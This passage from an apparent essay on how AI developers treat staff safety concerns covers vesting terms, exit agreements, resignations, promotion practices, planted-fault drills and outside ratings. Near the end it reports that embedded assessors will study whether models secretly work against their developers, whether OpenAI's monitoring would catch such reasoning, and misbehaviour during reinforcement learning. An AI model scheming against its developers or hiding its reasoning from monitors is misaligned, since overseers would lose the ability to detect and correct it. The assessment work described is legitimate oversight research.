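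A critic may also fall silent before she resigns. In *Quitting Before Leaving* (2008), Burris, Detert and Chiaburu found that employees who had detached themselves from their organisation spoke up less. When a persistent critic stops objecting, her manager may think she is satisfied when she is actually looking for another job. He should ask her whether the last answer she received resolved her concern.

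If an employee gets a reasoned answer to her concern and still can't accept how her team works, the developer can offer her a job on another team before she looks for one at another company.

### How managers rate people who challenge them

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris compared challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted practice, with supportive voice, which aims to preserve one. In a field study and experiments, managers rated people who used challenging voice as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They saw these people as less loyal and more threatening.

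The experiments make it less likely that the challengers were simply worse employees. But the experiments could not reproduce a long working relationship, in which a manager may learn that an awkward colleague is usually right. Whiting and colleagues (2012) also found that people thought better of employees who spoke up early, offered a solution or had relevant expertise. An evaluator who discovers a flaw the night before a release and doesn't know how to fix it may have the expertise, but lacks the other two advantages.

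Pointing out problems also seems to help a person's career less than suggesting improvements. In *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), Elizabeth McClean and colleagues studied military cadets and participants in an online experiment. Men who suggested improvements gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders, but women who did the same gained little. Neither men nor women gained the same benefit from pointing out problems.

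A small bias against critics in performance ratings compounds with each promotion. Suppose a company promotes the top-rated 20% of staff at each level, but rates critics 0.3 standard deviations lower than they deserve. If critics are a small minority, about 12.7% of them will be promoted instead of 20%. After two rounds, 1.6% will have reached the senior level instead of 4%. The senior staff who approve releases would then include fewer than half as many critics as they should on merit, even though no one decided to exclude them.

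### What a resigning employee forfeits

AI developers pay staff much of their income in shares or similar rights that *vest*, meaning that employees come to own them over time as they keep working there. Employees who leave normally forfeit whatever hasn't vested. Many companies also have a *cliff*, an initial period during which nothing vests.

Suppose an employee receives shares worth $4.8 million over four years, at a constant share price. She earns $100,000 of shares a month. With a one-year cliff, the first 12 months' worth vest together at the end of the first year. With no cliff, her shares vest every month.

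| She resigns after | Forfeits with a one-year cliff | Forfeits with no cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $4.8 million | $4.4 million |
| 11 months | $4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| 24 months | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

A vesting cliff matters most to employees who are about to reach it. After 11 months, staying one more month earns an employee $1.2 million of shares with a one-year cliff and $100,000 without it. If she has just found a serious flaw, the cliff gives her a strong reason to say nothing for a month.

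Removing the cliff helps longer-serving staff much less. If the employee leaves after two years and the share price has doubled, she forfeits $4.8 million with or without the cliff. That figure overstates her loss, because she would have had to work for those shares and can earn money elsewhere. A rival may offer her a similar grant. The full loss falls mainly on people who leave the industry, so the financial incentives favour moving to a rival over becoming an independent critic.

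Developers have recently shortened or removed their vesting cliffs. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was removing its cliff, which it had shortened from 12 months to six that April. The stated aim was to let new staff take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any shares vested. xAI had made a similar change. Anthropic staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Jacob Coxon, a former employee who told Axios that he resigned two months before reaching that point.

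Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because the company decides when sales happen and who can take part. In October 2025, OpenAI allowed current and former employees to sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A former employee who hopes to join the next sale has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A stock-market listing, which Anthropic has been planning, largely removes that reason. Once any initial ban on selling ends, usually after about six months, former staff can sell their shares on the open market without the company's help. Until they can sell, employees may worry that a public warning will lower the share price and cost them and their colleagues a lot of money.

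### Whether shares buy silence

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal looked for this effect at American companies that had misstated their accounts. They studied the stock options those companies gave to ordinary employees. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth little if the share price collapses when a fraud comes to light. Companies granted more options while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblowing allegation.

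This fits the idea that some managers used options to discourage whistleblowing, but the study has no direct evidence of their motives. A company with an inflated share price might also find options a cheap way to pay people. The misconduct was accounting fraud, which lowers the share price as soon as it becomes public. Raising a safety concern internally can protect the price by preventing an accident, so shares are likely to discourage public warnings more than private ones.

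Selling shares can also make people more outspoken. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes readers' reactions to an OpenAI employee's resignation essay. Some wanted everyone who quits over conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. One reader replied that people without money don't dare to tell the truth, and that a claim isn't false just because the person making it can afford to speak. Disclosure would still help, since someone who owns a rival's shares may gain from criticising her old employer.

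### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company (a *non-disparagement* agreement) and to keep that promise secret. Staff who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested shares. In cases that Vox examined, people had seven days to sign a long and complicated document.

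In the worked example above, an employee who left after two years would forfeit $2.4 million of unvested shares. If she refused to sign an agreement like OpenAI's, she could also lose the other $2.4 million, which she had already earned. That threat could silence her for life.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could discuss its terms, which is how the public learned of them.

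Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. Within days, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual. It also told them it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his.

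Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, though without threatening vested shares in the same way. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people who had signed one could say so, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone raising safety concerns.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview. He found the company's efforts sincere, but came to believe no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

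He resigned on 8 September, after four months. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*) and said he was leaving the industry. Axios reported that he still held shares in OpenAI.

No published account describes a specific concern that Coxon raised with Anthropic's managers. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He objected mainly to the race between companies, which no manager could have resolved.

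*'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. This doesn't answer the claim that safeguards are inadequate while companies race. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which came closer to an answer, although he may have been working on it before the resignation.

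### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework (its policy on handling dangerous models) and oversaw reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to The Indian Express. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic.

Robinson objected to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures get bigger as the systems become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. According to 凤凰网, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial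 risk control.

Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. With twelve launches in 42 months, or one every three and a half months, someone who has to finish the next report has little time to argue that the company should launch less often. A developer could give its senior safety staff a few weeks between launches to review the last one, with no reports due, though nobody has tested whether this would keep them at the company.

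OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI's pauses in August and September support the first claim. But Robinson argued that OpenAI tends to wait for problems before acting, and a pause after an incident is consistent with that argument.

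Others have left for different reasons. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to show ads in ChatGPT, and a safety researcher named Sharma left Anthropic, saying he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). A developer that wants to keep such people has to find out what each objects to. Robinson wanted changes that his employer could have made, but a good procedure for raising concerns probably would not have kept Coxon.

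### Retention figures

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles and other data. Its *State of Talent Report*, published in May 2025, estimated the share of recent hires still at each company after two years.

| Company | Still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
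| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. A preference for companies that staff consider safer could explain both results, but so could pay, growth and the chance of a valuable stock market listing. SignalFire's report predates the incidents and resignations of 2026, and public profiles don't show why someone left or whether they had raised a concern.

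Figures for safety staff alone are even less reliable. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This estimate came from a former employee who had become a critic, and it depended on whom he counted. No developer publishes retention figures for staff who have raised safety concerns.

A fast-growing company can have few long-serving employees even when retention is good. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. When such a person leaves, few colleagues may remember which warnings the company rejected and why.

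### The case for staying

An employee can see test results and internal plans, and can object before a release. After she leaves, she learns about most problems when everyone else does. Her replacement may also care less about safety, especially if news of her departure discourages careful people from applying.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed after publicly agreeing with Coxon. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making AI safe once it is far more capable than people. His position lets him work on that plan and tell Anthropic's leaders when it is inadequate.

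This argument can justify staying whatever happens. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War remained in the American government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could easily discount them. This let the dissenters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had listened to both sides. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that breaks the company's own limits, and showing the list to someone she trusts.

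### The case for leaving

An employee who resigns stops contributing to work she thinks is wrong and can speak more freely. She still has to keep the company's secrets, but no manager can reassign her or delay her promotion. Coxon used his resignation to urge researchers at other AI companies to demand different conditions, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Axios counted more than 115 million views of his post within about a day.

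A resignation can also be more convincing than criticism from someone who stays, particularly if leaving costs the employee money. Outsiders could reasonably suspect an employee with unvested shares of exaggerating the power of her company's technology to raise the company's value. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

But a person can only resign from a job once, and public resignations have less impact as they become common. Robinson wrote that his announcement had become "something of a cliché". An employee with a specific concern usually has more to gain by taking it to the board before resigning. If the board has heard her and she still thinks the company is doing serious harm, the case for leaving is much stronger.

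### Using conduct in promotion decisions

A developer can use the five-point scale from its job interviews to judge how current staff raise concerns. The evidence should be better than in an interview, because colleagues saw what happened and the person will often face the same managers and pressures again. For each promotion, the panel would ask for one or two examples of the candidate disagreeing with a decision, and check them against emails or meeting notes. As in an interview, the candidate should not lose marks if she had no occasion to raise a serious concern.

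For people who manage others, the panel should also ask how they handled concerns from their staff. A brilliant researcher may be bad at this. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied sales staff at 131 companies and found that the best salespeople were more likely to become managers but tended to be worse at managing. Research differs from sales, but the result is a reason not to give people power over releases mainly because they build good models.

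Promotion panels should not count how many concerns someone has raised, because staff would then raise trivial ones before each review. No published study has tested whether promoting people who raise concerns well makes their colleagues more likely to speak up. This effect is plausible because colleagues can see who is promoted, but it depends on their knowing why. If the promoted employee agrees, the announcement could say, "She delayed our spring release by a week because a test was wrong, and she was right to do it."

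### Crediting sound concerns that proved wrong

A developer should also reward people for well-founded concerns that turn out to be mistaken. Suppose another round of testing costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if a suspected danger is real. If each such danger has a 10% chance of being real, ten rounds would cost $20 million and prevent $50 million of harm on average. Staff would be right to raise all ten concerns, even though about nine would turn out to be mistaken. If the company rewards only the concerns that prove correct, staff will wait until they are nearly certain before speaking up.

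Judging a concern separately from its outcome is difficult. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions, many of them medical, to students and varied only the outcome. The students rated the same decision as better when it had ended well. A manager who knows that an alarm was false will therefore tend to think that raising it was foolish.

The simplest remedy is to score the concern before the investigation finishes, using only what the employee knew when she raised it. If she checked the log, stated her uncertainty and told the right person, she gets full credit whatever the outcome. The experiments support the diagnosis, but researchers have not shown that early scoring changes how often staff speak up.

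### Having someone else rate the critic

If an employee has criticised her manager's work, someone else should decide her next rating. The manager can supply facts, such as which projects she finished, but should not recommend a score. The other rater needs to read her work and talk to colleagues, because a rater who relies on the manager's summary will repeat any bias in it. It also helps to compare the new rating with the last one before the dispute, and to ask the rater for specific reasons if it has fallen.

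Burris's findings are the main argument for adding a second rater. Research on ratings also suggests that a second opinion adds information. In a 1997 meta-analysis, James Conway and Allen Huffcutt found a correlation of only about .34 between supervisors' and peers' ratings of the same person. But peers can resent a critic too, particularly if she delayed their launch, so a second rater may also penalize her. A developer could test the arrangement by having both raters assess a sample of critics and non-critics, and checking whether the gap between the groups is smaller in the independent ratings.

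Many criticisms never become formal complaints, so an employee should be able to ask for a different rater without explaining why, perhaps once every two years. If several people ask to avoid the same manager, that manager's supervisor should find out why.

### Training staff to escalate

Training should teach people whom to tell, how to state a concern and what to do after an inadequate reply. Pilots and surgical teams often learn a *two-challenge rule*. A person who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again, and if that also fails, she goes to someone else or stops the work if she can. At an AI developer, an evaluator might say, "This test left out 15 runs. Can you show me why that doesn't matter?" If her manager says there's no time, she would repeat the concern, tell him whom she will take it to, and then go to that person.

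The evidence for training is mixed. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the rule to trainee anaesthetists between two simulated operations, and the trainees challenged other doctors more effectively in the second. They may have improved partly because they were repeating the exercise. In a randomized experiment by Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016), experienced anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up were not clearly more likely to speak up in a simulation than those who had not.

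A workshop is a poor substitute for changing how managers respond. In Salazar and colleagues' experiment on surgical trainees, a few encouraging words from the senior surgeon made a large difference and took almost no effort. Managers should practise alongside their staff. An evaluator can rehearse objecting while her manager rehearses saying, "I hadn't thought of that. Give me until noon and I'll answer you in writing."

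### Protecting pay when people leave

Employment contracts should state that the company can't cancel a former employee's vested shares, or exclude her from a share sale, because she criticised the company or refused to sign something. They should also let shares vest monthly from the start. A developer can still require departing staff to protect its secrets, but it should not pay them to promise never to criticise it, since that promise would cover warnings about a dangerous model.

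The study by Call and colleagues and the timing of events in 2024 both support this indirectly. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their promises. Most of the former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, but all four current employees signed anonymously, perhaps because the change did not protect their jobs or unvested shares. We cannot know how many would have signed if OpenAI had kept the old terms.

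Protecting pay also makes it easier for staff to leave, so a developer that protects pay without answering concerns may lose its critics sooner. Staff who resign should be able to leave a list of the concerns they consider unsettled. The company should assign each concern to a named person with the authority to pursue it, and tell the former team who that person is.

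## How to check whether concerns are reaching decision-makers

A developer can check whether concerns reach its leaders by starting with a problem that certainly existed, either a real incident or a fault planted as a drill, and finding out who noticed it and how far their warning got. This tells it more than counting reports, because a low count can mean either that there were few problems or that many staff kept quiet. Outsiders know much less. The most detailed public rating is based on what companies promise in writing, and the outside assessors that OpenAI appointed in November 2026 are limited in whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

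### What to measure

The easiest figure to collect is the number of concerns per 100 staff. The company should count concerns that staff raise with managers as well as those that enter the formal system, because otherwise a team that settles its problems quickly will appear to raise few concerns. Evaluators will probably report more than accountants because their job is to look for danger, so the company should compare a team with its own past or with others doing similar work. If five people report the same flaw, the company should record both the number of problems and the number of people who reported them.

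A rise in the share of reports made anonymously suggests that staff are becoming more afraid to give their names. A low share is harder to interpret, because staff may feel safe giving their names or may doubt that the channel would hide their identity. That doubt is reasonable on a team where only two people could have known the details.

The average time a company takes to give a reasoned answer can be misleading because it excludes concerns that haven't been answered. If a company answers nine concerns in ten days each and ignores a tenth for 200 days, its average is still ten days. Managers can also meet a deadline by sending an empty reply, so someone outside their chain of command should read a sample of answers and check whether each one addresses the evidence. For a concern about a release, the company should record whether it answered before the release.

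If investigators uphold almost no concerns, staff may be raising trivial ones, or the investigators may be siding with managers. An outside expert can help determine which by re-examining some of the rejected concerns without knowing the original decision. Upholding nearly all concerns can also indicate a problem, because staff may be waiting until they are certain before they speak up.

A staff survey should ask about fear and futility separately, since they need different remedies. It could ask how far people agree that "raising a safety concern would harm my career" and that "if I raised one, somebody would deal with it". It should also ask whether they held back a safety concern in the past year. The most frightened employees may not reply. If 60% of staff respond, and 10% of respondents but 40% of non-respondents held back a concern, the true share is 22%. A company-wide average can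 also hide a few silenced teams, but showing managers the results for a team of six could expose individuals. An outside firm can keep the team results and tell the board which teams to look into.

There is no standard questionnaire for measuring whether staff speak up. Lainidi and colleagues reviewed health studies that used scales of speaking up, scales of staying silent, imaginary cases and surveys of the general safety climate, but could not establish which approach is best. A developer should therefore ask the same questions every year and look for changes, giving little weight to comparisons with other companies. It should also survey staff before and after any training in speaking up, because Lainidi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which attempts to get health workers to speak up had disappointing results.

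A warning can also lose its meaning before it reaches the board. "The test left out 15 runs, so we can't say the model is under the limit" may become "minor data issues, now resolved". To check for this, someone can take five concerns each quarter, compare the original messages with the summaries the directors read, and ask the people who raised the concerns whether the summaries are fair.

### A year without reports

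The number of reports depends on how many problems there are, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. A unit might produce three reports because staff reported three of its four problems, or because they reported three of its 30.

Suppose a unit of 200 people averages three reports a year. If reports arrive independently of each other, the chance of a year with none is e^−3, or about 5%. That is unusual enough to justify asking why, but a company with 20 such units should expect about one to have a year without reports by chance. Real reports also tend to cluster around releases, which makes years without reports more common than this estimate.

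The 5% is the chance that a healthy unit goes a year without reports. To estimate the chance that a unit without reports is healthy, the company also has to consider how common silenced units are. Suppose one unit in ten is silenced, and a silenced unit produces one report every two years on average. A silenced unit then has a 61% chance of producing no reports in a given year. After one year without reports, the chance that a unit is silenced rises from 10% to about 58%.

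Small teams are much harder to judge. A team of 20 with the same rate of reporting would average 0.3 reports a year, and would make no reports in about 74% of years even if everyone felt free to speak.

### Departures, pay and promotion

If 15% of a company's staff leave each year and 20 people raised concerns last year, the company should expect three of those 20 to leave. Five or more would leave by chance about 17% of the time, so five departures are weak evidence that something is wrong. Eight or more would leave by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so the company would need to explain that many departures.

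When only 20 people have raised concerns, even serious mistreatment can go unnoticed. If they left at twice the normal rate, eight or more would leave in only about 23% of years. Combining several years of records helps, as does talking to the people who left.

The company should compare departure rates among staff who raised concerns with those among colleagues in similar jobs who didn't, because safety researchers may get more offers from rivals than other staff do. For pay and promotion, it can check whether a person's ratings fell after she spoke up. Someone outside management should hold these records, because a manager could use a list of people who have raised concerns to punish them.

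### Reviewing incidents

After an incident, when nobody doubts that the problem was real, a reviewer from outside the teams involved can ask who knew or suspected something beforehand, whom they told and what answer they received. The remedy depends on what the reviewer finds.

| What the reviewer finds | What the company should fix |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the problem | The tests, the monitoring or the time staff have to read results |
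| Someone noticed it but thought it was harmless | Guidance on which results matter |
| Someone was worried but told nobody who could act | Whatever kept that person silent |
| Someone told a manager, who did not pass it on | How the manager handles concerns, and the routes around him |
| Leaders heard the warning and went ahead | How leaders weigh warnings |

According to The Wall Street Journal, the staff's concern in the Tumbler Ridge case reached OpenAI's leaders, who decided against calling the police. That would put the case in the last row. A review could also settle whether OpenAI's researchers had asked for better monitoring of its agents before the Hugging Face attack.

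Over time, these reviews give the company its most direct measure of whether concerns reach decision-makers. Suppose it reviews 12 incidents and finds that someone had been worried beforehand in eight of them, but that the concern reached a person who could stop the work in only two of those eight. Three-quarters of the concerns did not get through, which a count of reports to the formal system would not show.

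People won't admit they kept quiet about a concern if they expect to be punished for it, so the company should promise not to discipline anyone for failing to speak up, except in cases of deliberate concealment. In hindsight, people also often remember being more worried than they were, so the reviewer should check their accounts against messages and logs from the time.

Reviewing only failures makes every warning seem wise, so the company should review some releases that went well in the same way. If staff gave just as many warnings before those releases, leaders had less reason to treat the warnings before a failure as exceptional.

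### Drills with a planted fault

Serious incidents are rare, but a developer can test whether concerns get through by planting problems for staff to find. Airport security services already test screeners this way, with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners spot them. At an AI developer, someone outside the release team could insert a flaw into a draft test report and track whether anyone notices it and whether their concern reaches the release committee. At least one member of the committee has to know about the flaw and be ready to correct the report, so that no real decision depends on it.

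Suppose a company runs 20 drills. Someone notices the flaw in 16 of them and tells the person responsible in 14, but the correct figure reaches the committee in only six. Most of the failures happen after someone has spoken, so a campaign urging staff to speak up would do little good. The company needs to find out why the people responsible didn't pass the warnings on. Because 20 drills is a small sample, the true rate at which such warnings reach the committee could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

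Drills probably make a company look better than it is. An employee who suspects a flaw is part of a drill has little to fear from pointing it out. Pointing out a flaw in a table also doesn't show whether anyone would challenge a release the chief executive badly wants.

Frequent drills waste time, and staff may start to dismiss real faults as drills. The company should tell everyone that it runs drills, ask them to treat every fault as real, and never use the results to rate individuals. It should reveal each planted fault soon after the drill so that nobody keeps investigating it.

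### Comparing interview scores with later conduct

A developer that scores candidates on how they raise concerns should check whether the high scorers raise concerns once hired. It should compare only people who had a problem to report. Someone who hasn't seen the interview scores should rate each person's conduct on the same five-point scale.

As with Anthropic's interviews, the company would need about 120 such people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .25. Suppose it hires 100 people every January, none of them leaves, and one in ten faces a serious problem each year. It would have ten cases after one year, 30 after two, 60 after three and 100 after four, and would pass 120 in the fifth year. A company that hires 20 people a year would need more than ten years.

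It would take even longer in practice, because scores vary less among hires than among applicants. If a company hired only the higher-scoring half of its applicants, the correlation among those hired would fall to about .15. The company would then need about 330 cases, and it might rewrite the interview before collecting that many.

Developers that used the same interview questions and scoring scale could combine their records. Drills also save time because they give every new employee a comparable problem to report, but they show only how people behave in drills. Using them this way would require linking each employee's results to their interview scores, so a researcher outside management should do the analysis and keep the names from everyone else.

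### What outside ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria is "speak-up culture". To score well on it, a framework must include clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up when the company isn't complying with its rules. Scores run from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%.

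| Company | Score for speak-up culture |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% |
| G42 | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| xAI | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver | 0% |

Anthropic's framework provided for anonymous reports and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised anonymous reporting and prompt attention to reports. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, disclose that it helped write G42's framework. xAI scored well partly because it promised to protect staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

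These scores are weak evidence of what happens to an employee who speaks up. xAI scored 75% for a written promise, and a former engineer is suing the company, alleging that it fired him over safety complaints. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not follow through on their promises, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, despite having committed to share them.

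A low score can also mislead, because the researchers considered only each company's framework. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but leaves out that policy's promise not to retaliate. Google scored 0% even though its general code of conduct forbids retaliation. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

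The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, including practices that companies don't mention in their frameworks. In 2025, the institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which put the company ahead on one measure of openness. The other assessment gave OpenAI 25% on speak-up culture. The results differ because the two organisations looked at different documents.

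Anyone using an overall score to choose an employer should check how it is built. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, speak-up culture makes up less than 1% of a company's overall score. It is a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total.

A survey of employees would be more informative than another review of documents. An outside body could ask staff at every large developer whether they held back a safety concern in the past year, then publish the share who did at each company, along with the response rate. Journalists' interviews and open letters can't show that share because they include only people who chose to come forward.

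### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced the first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do this in tests or when used inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's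 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

All four projects are about models. None is meant to find out whether staff concerns reach OpenAI's leaders, and thezvi points out that none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The assessors might still hear about ignored warnings, because some will talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

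OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee who wants to tell them that her manager suppressed a warning can't count on keeping that from the company. Von Arx also said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff may have discussed a concern long before anyone reported it formally.

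Apollo's terms for publishing what employees say are stricter still. It needs either independent evidence or OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an *attestation*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she asked for a monitoring system in May and her director refused. Apollo can report this if it finds the request in records it can access. Otherwise, OpenAI must confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

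Requiring some confirmation seems reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But a company shouldn't be able to block an account of its own failure to listen. A fairer rule would let Apollo report that several employees on different teams had independently made the same claim, and print OpenAI's denial beside it. Under the current terms, Apollo could at least publish how many attestations it asked for and how many OpenAI refused.

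Apollo has more protection for its other findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

Critics say OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers it fired in October, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI told NPR (via Boise State Public Radio) that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to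 employees who are not on the approved list.

Letting assessors choose interviewees at random would make a large difference. If a fifth of employees had held back a safety concern, an assessor who interviewed 30 employees at random would have about a 0.1% chance (0.8^30) of meeting none of them. Some of those who had held back might not admit it, however. Nobody can calculate that chance when the company picks the 30 people. The interviews could cover whom people told and what happened next, so they would require little or no access to the designs OpenAI wants to protect.
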